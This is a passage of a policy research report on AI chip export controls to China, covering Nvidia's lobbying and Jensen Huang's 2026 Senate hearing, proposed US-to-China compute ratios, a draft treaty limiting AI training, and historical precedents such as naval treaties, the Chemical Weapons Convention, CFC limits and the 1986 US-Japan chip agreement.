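The events of December 2025 are the best evidence that Huang's access mattered. Fortune (2025) reported that on December 3 he met Trump and had a separate closed-door meeting with the Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee. That month, House and Senate negotiators left GAIN out of the defence bill, and Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China.

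Warren accused Huang of lobbying to kill GAIN. Banks has said that Nvidia lobbied him to abandon the bill, so there is little doubt that the company tried to stop it. It is much harder to say that GAIN was dropped because of the lobbying. Negotiators often drop clauses that, like GAIN, only one chamber has passed. Republican leaders may also have wanted to avoid a fight with a president who was about to loosen controls on the same chips.

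Nvidia won when a few negotiators, or the president, decided in private, but it lost badly in open votes. A House committee approved the AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security bills almost unanimously soon after Nvidia's most expensive year of lobbying. Contacts are more useful in private decisions, so this pattern fits the view that access mattered more than money. It would also fit if the president simply wanted the sales and his party's leaders went along.

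In January 2026 BIS wrote the H200 decision into its rules, with conditions that included a volume limit. By May it had approved roughly 880,000 chips, which would be worth about $26 billion at $30,000 each, but Nvidia had reported at most $3.3 billion of licensed H200 sales by the end of October. Some of the approvals were for AMD's chips, and buyers may take time to use their licences, but Beijing's limits on purchases explain much of the gap. Those limits had already made the H20 reversal nearly worthless to Nvidia.

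### How the 2026 bills got further than GAIN

Lawmakers added AI OVERWATCH to the new defence bill in July 2026, according to Mills. Warren issued her statement about Huang's private dinner with Republican senators the same month. If Huang used the dinner to argue against AI OVERWATCH, he did not keep it out of the defence bill.

By early September both the administration and ITI opposed the chip bills. Meanwhile, Warren pressed Trump to confirm that Huang would not be "at the negotiating table", Mills wrote. Warren was concerned that Nvidia's interests would shape the government's position on China. If Huang took part, it would also be harder to separate lobbying from trade policy, because the lobbyist would be helping to make the policy.

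The bills had several advantages over GAIN. Both senators and a House committee supported them, so the House had less reason to treat them as the Senate's idea. Their sponsors had softened some terms, for example by shortening the Blackwell ban. The bills also had broader support among conservative groups, and evidence of smuggling had grown since 2025.

Anthropic's lobbying may have helped the bills too, but its effect is as hard to measure as that of Nvidia's. Anthropic spent about $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and 26% more in the second, while the bills were advancing. But it had many other reasons to lobby in those months, and the House committee's votes were so lopsided that the bills would probably have passed without Anthropic's help.

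### Huang's resignation and return

Huang stepped down on November 12, 2026, amid allegations about an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect the executive of ties to Chinese intelligence. Colette Kress briefly ran the company before the board reinstated Huang. Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Trump called Huang twice during his absence and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have administration officials reassure the board about his return.

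That is remarkable access for a chief executive, especially one who had just resigned. The administration was willing to help Huang keep his job, but in the same month BIS acted against Nvidia's interests by issuing its rule on remote access, to close a route by which the company's chips reached Chinese users.

House lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on December 1. Two days later he was the only witness at a public Senate Banking Committee hearing, *Protecting America's AI Advantage*. He had met privately with the committee's Republican members a year earlier. Several committee members, including Banks, Warren and Pete Ricketts, had sponsored the chip bills.

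In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", and told Nvidia to preserve its records. Warren accused Huang of lying to the public and investors to justify sales to China. Ricketts called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board and told Huang he didn't believe a word he said.

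Huang said Nvidia had followed the law and had not sold restricted chips to anyone it believed would divert them. A Justice Department official said the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. Huang said smuggling happened further down the supply chain, after computer makers had built the chips into their systems. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out Nvidia's chips, Huang said it was hard to know the final users because "they're not my customers".

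It is unconfirmed that Nvidia has dropped its opposition or that Huang supports GAIN or any of the 2026 bills, although Banks said Huang was now "for" his bill. Huang had agreed only that Americans should get the best chips first. At the hearing he still argued that American companies should be able to sell older generations of chips abroad if the government allowed it, which Senator Katie Britt called "totally unacceptable". After the hearing Banks said that Huang "wants to sell more", according to PBS News' *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'* (2026).

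Huang's position is compatible with part of AI OVERWATCH. A company that only wants to sell older chips loses little from the Blackwell ban, but the review of H200 licences would apply to the chips he wants to sell.

On the day of the hearing, Scott approved attaching the three bills. They were closer to becoming law than GAIN had ever been, but both chambers still had to pass the final text and Trump had to sign it. The White House told Newsweek that it had been "very consistent" in wanting the most advanced chips to go to American companies. That sounds compatible with a Blackwell ban, but it is not an endorsement of the bills.

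### Money, access and Trump's own aims

Lobbying money has the least evidence behind it of the possible causes of the outcome. Nvidia accounted for under 5% of the $109 million in technology lobbying cited in the headline of Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026), assuming that figure covers 2025. Meta spent several times as much on lobbying as Nvidia in the second quarter of 2026. Nvidia's lobbying spending rose sharply before it lost the H20 decision in April 2025, and the largest increase came after it won the reversal.

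Nvidia's access depends partly on money, because its lobbying budget pays for the people who maintain its contacts. But a smaller chipmaker could not have bought the same access for $5 million. Huang would have had Trump's attention without any registered lobbyists, because he runs one of the world's most valuable companies and American AI companies depend on its chips.

Nvidia's access has had mixed results. It did not prevent the H20 ban, the addition of AI OVERWATCH to the defence bill or the November rule on remote access, but it came shortly before Nvidia's two victories in December 2025. Huang may have persuaded Trump to allow the H200, or Trump may have already decided to allow it and told Huang in person. The meeting would look equally important from outside in either case.

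Trump had at least two reasons of his own to allow the sales. He could offer Beijing looser chip controls, as the relaxation of the software rules in July 2025 suggests, and the sales brought the government revenue. A 25% charge on $2.4 billion of sales comes to $600 million, about 120 times what Nvidia spent on lobbying in 2025. Trump also kept the ban on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia would have gained most from selling. An administration that simply did what Nvidia asked would have been less likely to keep that ban.

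Still, Nvidia's lobbying may have shaped Trump's aims. If Trump accepted the argument for keeping Chinese developers on American chips, he could have heard it from Sacks, Huang or both. The sequence of decisions doesn't show whether Huang persuaded Trump or Trump already agreed with him.

Beijing's role is easier to identify because Chinese officials acted after Washington had made its decisions. Lobbying may help explain why Nvidia received licences, but not why so few of the chips reached Chinese companies. The compute ratio depends on the chips that arrive. For most of the period from August 2025 to October 2026, Beijing limited China's supply of licensed Nvidia chips more than Washington did.

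The scandal came too late to explain why the House committee approved the bills or why lawmakers added AI OVERWATCH to the defence bill in July. It may explain why the bills survived the stage at which GAIN failed, since few lawmakers would have wanted to be seen removing them for Nvidia's sake after the Megaspeed reports. But the bills also had broader support than GAIN and more evidence of smuggling behind them, and two defence bills are too few to show how much each difference contributed.

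Lutnick may soon provide more evidence. The Senate committee has authorized a subpoena if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17. It could ask him what Teter requested in their conversations and whether the department changed any decision as a result. Dated records of those requests, and of the department's plans before and after them, would be much better evidence of Nvidia's influence than its lobbying totals.

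## What ratios of US to Chinese compute have been proposed?

Most proposals for a ratio of US to Chinese compute come from Americans who want Washington to enforce it alone, through export controls. The United States now has roughly ten times as much compute as China. Representative John Moolenaar proposed keeping the ratio at 10 to 1 or higher, and later proposed 20 to 1. Two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace have suggested 8 or 9 to 1. A BIS rule from January 2026 uses a ratio of 2 to 1, but it applies to sales of each chip model, not to the two countries' total compute.

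Neither government is known to have proposed a negotiated ratio. A draft treaty from 2025 would put the same limits on AI training in both countries. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in September and November 2026 without announcing any limit on compute.

### How large is the US lead?

Phillips-Robins and Tan, the Carnegie researchers, estimate that the United States has 9 to 12 times as much compute as China. A firmer number would require better estimates of how many chips China has installed, how many it makes, imports and smuggles, and how long chips last.

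Uncertainty about smuggling alone could produce a range at least that wide. If China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, a ratio of 10 to 1 would mean the United States had about 20 million. The estimate of smuggled chips is 660,000, but the ratio would be about 12 to 1 if the true number were at the low end of the estimate's range, and about 7 to 1 if it were at the high end.

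Feith cites a forecast that Huawei's 2026 output will be 1% to 2% of the American total. This suggests a much larger US lead, but the forecast leaves out the foreign chips China has accumulated.

Analysts also have to decide how to count rented chips. If ByteDance rented 50,000 chips in Malaysia from an American cloud company, the chips would count toward neither country by location, toward the United States by owner, and toward China by user.

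### The 2 to 1 limit on each chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets a cumulative limit on H200 sales to China. An exporter may send China and Macau up to half the total TPP of all the chips of the same model that have gone to American customers since it first went on sale. If American customers had bought 4 million H200s since the launch, Nvidia could sell 2 million to China, all at once. Phillips-Robins and Tan think the rule could allow about that many.

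The rule doesn't fix the ratio of US to Chinese compute because it covers each chip model separately. American companies also buy Blackwell chips, which increase US compute without raising the number of H200s Nvidia can sell to China. China has Huawei's chips and smuggled ones, and could also buy AMD's MI325X, which has its own limit.

An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, so selling 2 million H200s to China would roughly double its compute. If the US stayed at the equivalent of 20 million H100s and China went from 2 million to 4 million, the ratio of US to Chinese compute would fall from 10:1 to 5:1.

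But US compute is growing fast. The American production that Feith's source forecasts for 2026 is equivalent to about 16 million H100s in eight-bit performance. If three quarters of that stayed in the United States, the ratio after the same sale would be between 7 and 8 to 1. Washington can therefore allow more chip sales to China without changing the ratio if American companies build faster.

The rule also makes exporters certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. The GAIN AI Act would have required something similar. The Semiconductor Industry Association had told Congress that no company could honestly sign such a certificate, yet BIS had approved about 880,000 chips for China by May 2026. Either the association exaggerated the problem or BIS has not been checking the certificates strictly.

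### Moolenaar's 10 to 1, then 20 to 1

Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wants to hold China's total compute to 10% of the US total. He asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for this limit in an August 2025 letter published by the Select Committee on the CCP (2025). He warned of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". Huawei already makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system beats Nvidia's NVL72 on one benchmark but uses more than five times as many chips, according to a later letter from the Select Committee on China (2025).

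Under Moolenaar's plan, US intelligence agencies would estimate China's compute every year. BIS could allow sales only while the United States had at least ten times as much. He would also limit sales to chips slightly better than the best that China makes in large numbers. He argued that this would keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware without giving them enough to catch up.

In April 2026 he introduced a much stricter version, the SCALE Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026) would make BIS presume denial for any sale that took adversaries' compute above 5% of the US total, a ratio of 20 to 1. The limit covers China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and North Korea together and includes chips their companies rent abroad. The US total includes only chips inside the United States. The chips ByteDance rents in Malaysia would therefore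 count toward the adversaries' total, but they wouldn't count toward the US total if Anthropic rented them instead.

Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that China alone already exceeds 5%. The SCALE Act would therefore block nearly all sales once its limits took effect, which could be up to a year after it became law.

The bill's quality limit would rule out most of the chips Nvidia has offered China anyway. An exported chip could be at most 10% better than the best Chinese chip that meets at least a quarter of demand in the restricted countries. If no Chinese chip met that much demand, BIS would have to refuse all sales. If Huawei's Ascend 910C did, the H200 would still be over the limit because it has 32% more processing power. Even the H20 would probably fail, because its memory bandwidth is about 25% higher than the 910C's.

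The Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026) says the bill would let American companies keep competing where doing so is safe. These limits would leave them very little to sell in China. The SCALE Act is not one of the three chip bills that lawmakers are attaching to the defence bill.

### The case for 8 or 9 to 1

Phillips-Robins and Tan assume that the Trump administration will keep selling chips to China and look for a way to limit the risk. They would allow chips about as good as China's own but limit the number sold so that the US kept perhaps 8 or 9 times as much compute as China, a little below today's ratio. The Biden administration, in which Phillips-Robins advised the commerce secretary, had a stricter policy of keeping "as large of a lead as possible".

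The number of chips each target would allow depends heavily on how much compute China already has. The table is based on an assumed US total equivalent to 20 million H100s and doesn't account for growth in either country or the proposed limits on chip quality. Those limits would rule out the H200, which is used here only as a familiar unit.

| Target ratio | H200s China could add if the ratio is now 9 to 1 | H200s China could add if the ratio is now 12 to 1 |
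|---|---|---|
| 20 to 1 (SCALE Act) | None | None |
| 10 to 1 (Moolenaar's 2025 letter) | None | 330,000 |
| 9 to 1 | None | 560,000 |
| 8 to 1 | 280,000 | 830,000 |

BIS had approved about 880,000 chips by May 2026, more than any number in the table, although US compute has grown since then, so the proposed ratios would allow more chips.

Phillips-Robins and Tan warn that updating the estimate only once a year would make mistakes more harmful. The government could approve or block a whole year's orders based on a bad estimate, and the chips would stay in use for years. They would choose a stricter ratio if underestimating China is the greater danger, and a looser one if the greater danger is that American companies lose sales for no security benefit.

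No chipmaker or large lab is known to have responded publicly to Moolenaar's ratios or Phillips-Robins and Tan's. Nvidia welcomed the January rule, saying it would let American chipmakers compete and "support high paying jobs and manufacturing in America", according to NewsNation's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*. Anthropic wants the United States to sell China no AI chips, which would raise the ratio, but it has stated its goal as a lead of 12 to 24 months rather than as a ratio.

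### A draft treaty that limits training

A ratio that the US government enforces alone restricts only China's compute, so American companies never have to give up chips to meet it. A treaty could restrict both countries' compute.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that the United States and China would lead together. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, until developers could build it safely. Scher and colleagues think this might take decades.

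The treaty's main limit is on the number of calculations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. These limits are strict enough that they would have banned the training of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24.

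Anyone keeping more computing power in one place than 16 H100s provide would have to put the chips in a monitored facility. An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the banned level, but only a week to reach the level that needs approval. The 230,000 chips in xAI's Colossus fleet could reach the banned level in a little over an hour, even if all of them were H100s.

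Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, power use, whistleblowers and inspections. At first, inspectors would need regular physical access to the chips. Later, mechanisms built into the chips might show whether a company was training a new model or running an old one. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because otherwise developers could keep improving their models without using more compute.

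The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would in practice create parity in the size of the largest training runs, but it doesn't set a ratio of US to Chinese compute. American companies could still own far more chips and use them to run existing models. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would give up the US technological lead and impose costs on industry, and they say that the political will for it does not exist.

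### Can governments count chips the way they counted warships?

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s set ratios between fleets by tonnage, a measure of the ships' weight. One objection to a compute ratio is that chips have no equally simple measure. Their processing power depends on the number format used in calculations, and their usefulness also depends on memory, software and the connections between chips.

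The choice of number format could change the ratio considerably, even if no new chips were installed. Suppose the ratio is 10 to 1 when measured with eight-bit numbers, and B300s make up half of US compute. Measuring the B300s with four-bit numbers instead would raise their counted compute by two thirds. If China had no chips that could use this format, the ratio would become about 13 to 1.

But BIS's January rule already uses a workable measure, comparing the total TPP of chips sold in each country. Negotiators could do the same for all installed chips once they had agreed on a format. The SCALE Act would use several measures, including memory bandwidth, and apply its 5% limit to each. Warship tonnage was also an imperfect measure, since two ships of the same weight could have very different guns and armour. Governments need a measure that both sides accept, even if it misses some differences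 in quality.

Counting the chips is a more serious problem. Chips are easier to hide than battleships, and smugglers have probably brought hundreds of thousands of AI chips into China. Inspectors could find large data centres more easily because these sites need so much power. Finding them may be enough to enforce a limit on training, since developers need thousands of chips to train a leading model. A ratio would be harder to check because it would also have to cover chips at many smaller sites.

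### What have Trump and Xi agreed on AI?

Talks between the US and Chinese governments have so far dealt with communication and human control. The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Geneva talks did not continue after the US administration changed.

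Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to China in May 2026 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). At their September summit in Washington, they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about the risks and benefits of AI, with its next meeting due by November, and on setting up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

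Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is less specific. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Neither side has explained how the military agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

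Neither government announced a compute limit after the September or November meeting, and the dispute over chip exports remains unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that American labs needed to keep their technological lead and that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, so the US seems unlikely to offer to limit its own compute soon. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

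### Three ways to reach a ratio

Suppose the two governments agreed on a ratio, r, of US compute (U) to Chinese compute (C). Let U = 10 and C = 1, which is close to today's balance. The governments could reach the target in three basic ways, or combine them.

- Chipmakers can produce more chips and sell them to China while US compute stays the same. China needs U/r units in total, so the extra sales are U/r − C.
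- If chipmakers can't produce more, they can send China chips that American customers would otherwise have bought. Moving d units lowers the US total by d and raises China's by d. Solving (U − d)/(C + d) = r gives d = (U − rC)/(1 + r).
- The United States can limit its own compute to rC while China's stays the same.

The table gives the results in units, where one unit is all the compute that China has now.

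| Target ratio | Extra sales to China | Chips diverted from US buyers | US cap alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 8 (a 20% cut) |
| 2 to 1 | 4 | 2.67 | 2 (an 80% cut) |
| 1 to 1 | 9 | 4.5 | 1 (a 90% cut) |

If one unit is about 2 million H100s, China would need about 500,000 more H200s to reach 8 to 1, fewer than the roughly 600,000 that were waiting in Hong Kong in November. Reaching 2 to 1 would take about 8 million H200s, worth $240 billion at $30,000 each. Parity would take 18 million, worth $540 billion, which is more than Nvidia's annual revenue at its latest quarterly pace.

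Diversion requires fewer chips because each one subtracts from the US total and adds to China's. At a ratio of 2 to 1, American companies would have about 27% less compute than they otherwise would. Washington would have to change the January rule, which is supposed to prevent such diversion.

American companies wouldn't necessarily have to scrap any chips to meet the cap. The United States could freeze its compute at 10 units until China reached 5, which is five times as much as China has now. That would take about 18 months if China's compute tripled every year, the rate that Epoch AI estimated for Chinese labs' training compute. If China could add only Huawei's chips, at the rate forecast for 2026, it would take at least 13 years. The length of the freeze would therefore depend largely on how many foreign chips China could get.

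## How have industries acted when governments negotiated limits on their products?

Companies have sometimes supported international limits on their own products. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, backed a worldwide limit on them. American chemical companies campaigned for the treaty that banned chemical weapons. In the 1980s American chipmakers asked the US government to negotiate a share of the Japanese market for them. But in 1927 American shipbuilders paid a man to work against naval limits.

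The companies that supported an agreement expected to do better with it than without it, while the shipbuilders could only lose orders. None of the four cases closely matches a compute ratio, and a handful of well-known cases can only suggest what might matter.

### Warships and William Shearer

The closest precedent for a negotiated compute ratio is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to keep the tonnage of their battleships at a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3, and to build almost no new ones for ten years. They did not limit the number of cruisers, which are smaller and faster. In 1927 President Calvin Coolidge invited the other naval powers to Geneva to extend the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

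American shipyards stood to lose navy orders. British yards would have faced limits too, but that did not help the American yards, because the British did not compete with them for the US Navy's business.

Three shipbuilders sent William Shearer to the Geneva conference as their "observer". This became a scandal in 1929, when he sued them for $257,655 in back pay. According to Time's *National Affairs*, he said that he had spent a six-figure sum to "break up" the conference and that the companies had paid him only $25,000. The Australian Press Association's *Big Navies* reported that the president of one of the companies told a Senate committee they had paid him about $46,750 in total. That figure may include pay for work he did after the conference.

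Witnesses disagreed about how much Shearer had achieved. The journalist Drew Pearson testified that Shearer "appeared to be a real influence" against good relations between Britain and the United States and often spent time with the naval experts, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *U.S. Naval Scandal* (1929). William Bridgeman, Britain's former navy minister, complained of deliberate misrepresentation at Geneva. In *Against Britain*, he recalled saying that Britain would not dispute the American claim to parity, and said that someone had twisted his words. But Shearer testified that no American delegate had wanted the talks to fail, according to the Australian Press Association's *Big Navy Propaganda*.

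Historians usually attribute the failure of the talks to a dispute over cruisers. Britain wanted many light ones to protect its trade routes, and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones with heavier guns. That disagreement would have existed without Shearer. The three main naval powers agreed on cruiser limits in London in 1930, although shipbuilders still had the same interest in preventing them.

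Shearer had good reason to exaggerate his influence, since he was suing for his fee. He had also told the head of one shipyard that he had obtained a secret British document and that it had influenced a bill to build fifteen cruisers, according to the United Press Association's *American Shipbuilders*. But his employers also had good reason to play down their part. Bethlehem Steel told President Herbert Hoover that its leaders could not recall hearing of Shearer until months after the conference.

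It is also unclear how much the shipbuilders influenced Shearer, who seems to have already opposed naval limits and had allies inside the navy when they hired him. He had tried to get a court order to stop the navy from sinking ships under the 1922 treaty, and he said that naval officers had supplied the data he used at Geneva, according to the United Press Association's *U.S. Naval Scandal*.

American shipbuilders also looked for other work. They spent $143,000, about three times what Shearer received, lobbying for the Merchant Marine Act of 1928, which subsidized merchant shipping.

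The naval case is a poor guide to AI chips for two reasons. Governments bought the warships, so they could keep to a ratio by ordering fewer. Private companies buy most AI chips, so a government would have to restrict their purchases. American shipyards also could not expect to sell battleships to Japan, but a ratio that let China catch up could bring Nvidia new customers.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1993, bans developing, producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons. American chemical companies did not sell such weapons, but they made chemicals for medicines and pesticides that could also be used in weapons. The treaty's reporting rules and foreign inspections could take up the companies' time and money and expose their trade secrets.

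The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules depended on how dangerous a chemical was and how much of it a plant made. At an April 1997 hearing, Senator Joe Biden said that 11 American facilities handled chemicals in the most dangerous group, fewer than 35 handled the next, and about 100 made more than 30 tons a year of common chemicals that weapons makers could use indirectly (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997). He said as many as 1,800 other companies would only have to file reports. Oil refineries and makers of plastics and explosives were exempt.

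The industry had helped write these rules. Fred Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), said its members had worked on the treaty for about 20 years and had run repeated trial inspections. Their top priority was protecting confidential business information. By the time the Senate debated the treaty, they had already resolved many of the issues that might have led them to oppose it.

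American chemical companies also stood to lose trade if the Senate rejected the convention. It restricted trade in certain chemicals with countries that stayed out, a penalty that American negotiators had demanded to pressure hostile states. The CMA estimated that this would put $500 million to $600 million of the companies' trade at risk each year, according to the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Industry, business support CWC*. That is at most about 1% of the more than $60 billion of chemicals the industry exported each year, so the penalty probably strengthened the industry's support but doesn't fully explain it. Companies also wanted to avoid any association with poison gas, and the treaty would hold foreign competitors to standards that American companies already met.

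Opponents suspected a worse motive, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that the CMA hoped to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries such as Iran. Webber told senators that he was "outraged" by such claims, and a Commerce Department official testified that American export controls would stay in place.

Smaller companies had more reason to worry. Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman, said that the CMA spoke for only 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000. He quoted former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who argued that regulation is easier for big companies to handle and protects them from smaller competitors. An executive of Dixie Chemical feared that inspectors could learn his company's methods just by seeing how it had arranged its equipment. But an association of 260 mostly small chemical makers supported the treaty, as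 *Business backs the CWC* noted.

The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26. Process Engineering's *Chemical weapons ban in force* attributes the result to support from the Republicans George Bush and Bob Dole, and to President Bill Clinton's promise to withdraw if the spread of chemical weapons threatened American security. The industry's support made it harder to argue that the treaty would ruin American business, but the industry probably influenced the treaty's text more than the vote.

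This case is more relevant to inspections than to a compute ratio. It suggests that companies may accept foreign inspectors if the companies help design the inspections and can protect their secrets. But the treaty let chemical companies keep selling nearly all their existing products, while a compute ratio could limit sales of the chipmakers' main product.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Companies used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists suggested that these chemicals destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs. It promised to stop making them if credible research showed a serious threat, but it spent the next decade arguing that the evidence was too weak to justify more regulation.

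In September 1986 DuPont, which had opposed limits on CFCs, called for a worldwide limit on emissions. The following year, the Montreal Protocol committed governments to halve CFC production by about the end of the century.

DuPont said it was following the science. A company official later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week in March 1988 when DuPont decided to stop making CFCs altogether. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that commercial interests mattered a great deal and that DuPont had really made its choice in 1986.

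Their explanation starts with spray cans. In the 1970s the United States phased out most CFC sprays, while European governments let their companies continue. As a result, American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market and had too many factories. CFC prices did not rise in real terms for more than a decade, so the business made little money.

DuPont had identified possible substitutes by 1980, but they cost more, and customers would not switch while CFCs were cheap. A worldwide limit would solve this problem by making CFCs scarce. DuPont expected the new chemicals to sell for five to ten times as much, and expected that only a few large companies would be able to make them. Most customers could afford the increase. If a $500 refrigerator contains $1 of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price adds only $9 to the cost.

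DuPont also expected strict American rules if there was no treaty. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency said that only an immediate cut of 85% would stop chlorine building up in the atmosphere. Rules that applied only in the United States could have repeated the experience with spray cans. DuPont's support for the protocol depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage. This fits its 1987 testimony that there was no crisis "that demands unilateral regulation", quoted in *Du Pont*, a hostile account of the company.

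Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, argues in *Lost in ozone again* (2011) that the threat of regulation made companies pursue the advances that proved substitutes would work. Those advances came after governments had decided on the 50% cut, he wrote, and he rejects the popular view that the Montreal Protocol was easy because companies already had substitutes. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. disputes Parson's account.

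The disagreement is partly about what counts as having a substitute. Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011) says Parson accepts that chemists could name a couple of dozen candidates soon after 1974. DuPont said in 1986 that it would need about five years to bring alternatives to market with the right incentives. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that company officials still thought in 1988 that substitutes for the main uses were at least five years away. So DuPont knew which chemicals to work on but did not yet have products to sell. That was enough for it to accept a limit, but probably not to make it ask for one without the threat of regulation.

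Scientific findings explain the timing of DuPont's decision better than the decision itself. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 alarmed the public and made regulation much more likely. But DuPont still said in its 1986 statement that current emissions posed no immediate danger. The evidence was much stronger by March 1988, when DuPont announced its phase-out within a week of a major scientific report.

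DuPont's change of position "single-handedly destroyed" the industry's united front against limits, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005). The French producer Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations, but governments signed it anyway. They later tightened it, and it has stopped 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

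AI chips have no similar substitute, because a new chip that trains models just as well would count as much towards a compute limit as the one it replaced. CFCs were also a minor, barely profitable business for DuPont, while data-centre products bring in more than nine tenths of Nvidia's revenue. Governments limiting CFCs could point to a visible hole in the ozone layer, but there is much less agreement about the dangers of AI.

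### The 1986 chip agreement with Japan

American chipmakers have asked for a negotiated ratio before, though it was a ratio of sales. In the early 1980s, Japanese companies took over most of the memory chip market, and American companies accused them of selling below cost. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) also complained that American companies had only about 11% of the Japanese market but 55% of the European one.

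The American industry disagreed about what to ask for. Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, distinguishes companies that sold chips, such as Intel and Micron, from those that made them mainly for their own products, such as IBM. The sellers wanted higher prices, while IBM, which also bought huge numbers of chips, wanted lower ones. When the Semiconductor Industry Association drafted a formal complaint in 1985, Intel and AMD supported a version that threatened limits on Japanese imports, but IBM and other large buyers had the threat removed. Micron and others then filed their own complaints about Japanese prices.

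These complaints gave American negotiators a strong threat. The Commerce Department calculated preliminary duties of up to 188% on some Japanese chips, and the duties would remain if there was no deal. In July 1986 Japan agreed to stop its companies from selling chips too cheaply. In a secret letter, it also recognized the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies would have slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years.

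The two governments soon disagreed about whether this was a promise. By early 1987 the foreign share had risen only from 8.5% to 9.0%, and President Ronald Reagan put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. A little over half of that amount was punishment for the lack of progress on market share.

Japan's trade ministry raised prices by pressing companies to make and export fewer chips. When demand for computers recovered in 1988, the price of a common memory chip rose from about $2.20 to $3.50. The agreement enriched the Japanese companies it targeted, which earned an estimated $1.2 billion that year from one type of memory chip alone. It also helped South Korean companies such as Samsung, which it did not cover.

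High prices also led to smuggling. Traders bought chips cheaply in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and reportedly drove them into the United States. A car boot could hold about 25,000 chips, so a price difference of $2 per chip was worth $50,000 a trip.

American computer makers paid for much of this. In 1989 IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem formed their own lobby group, and the US government told the chipmakers and their customers to settle their differences. A new agreement in 1991 dropped the price rules but kept the 20% target. Foreign companies' share reached 20.2% at the end of 1992 but later fell to about 18%.

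The SIA clearly influenced the outcome. During the negotiations its representatives often sat in the next room, ready to say what they would accept. It spent only about $1 million a year in Washington, but Intel's chairman, Robert Noyce, reportedly spent a fifth of his time there in the early 1980s. Timing also mattered. The industry had got little help in 1982, but by 1985 the administration was under pressure over the trade deficit and wanted to be seen opening the Japanese market.

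The agreement helped the industry less than its supporters had hoped. Micron's sales grew sixfold in two years, but no American company that had left the main memory market returned.

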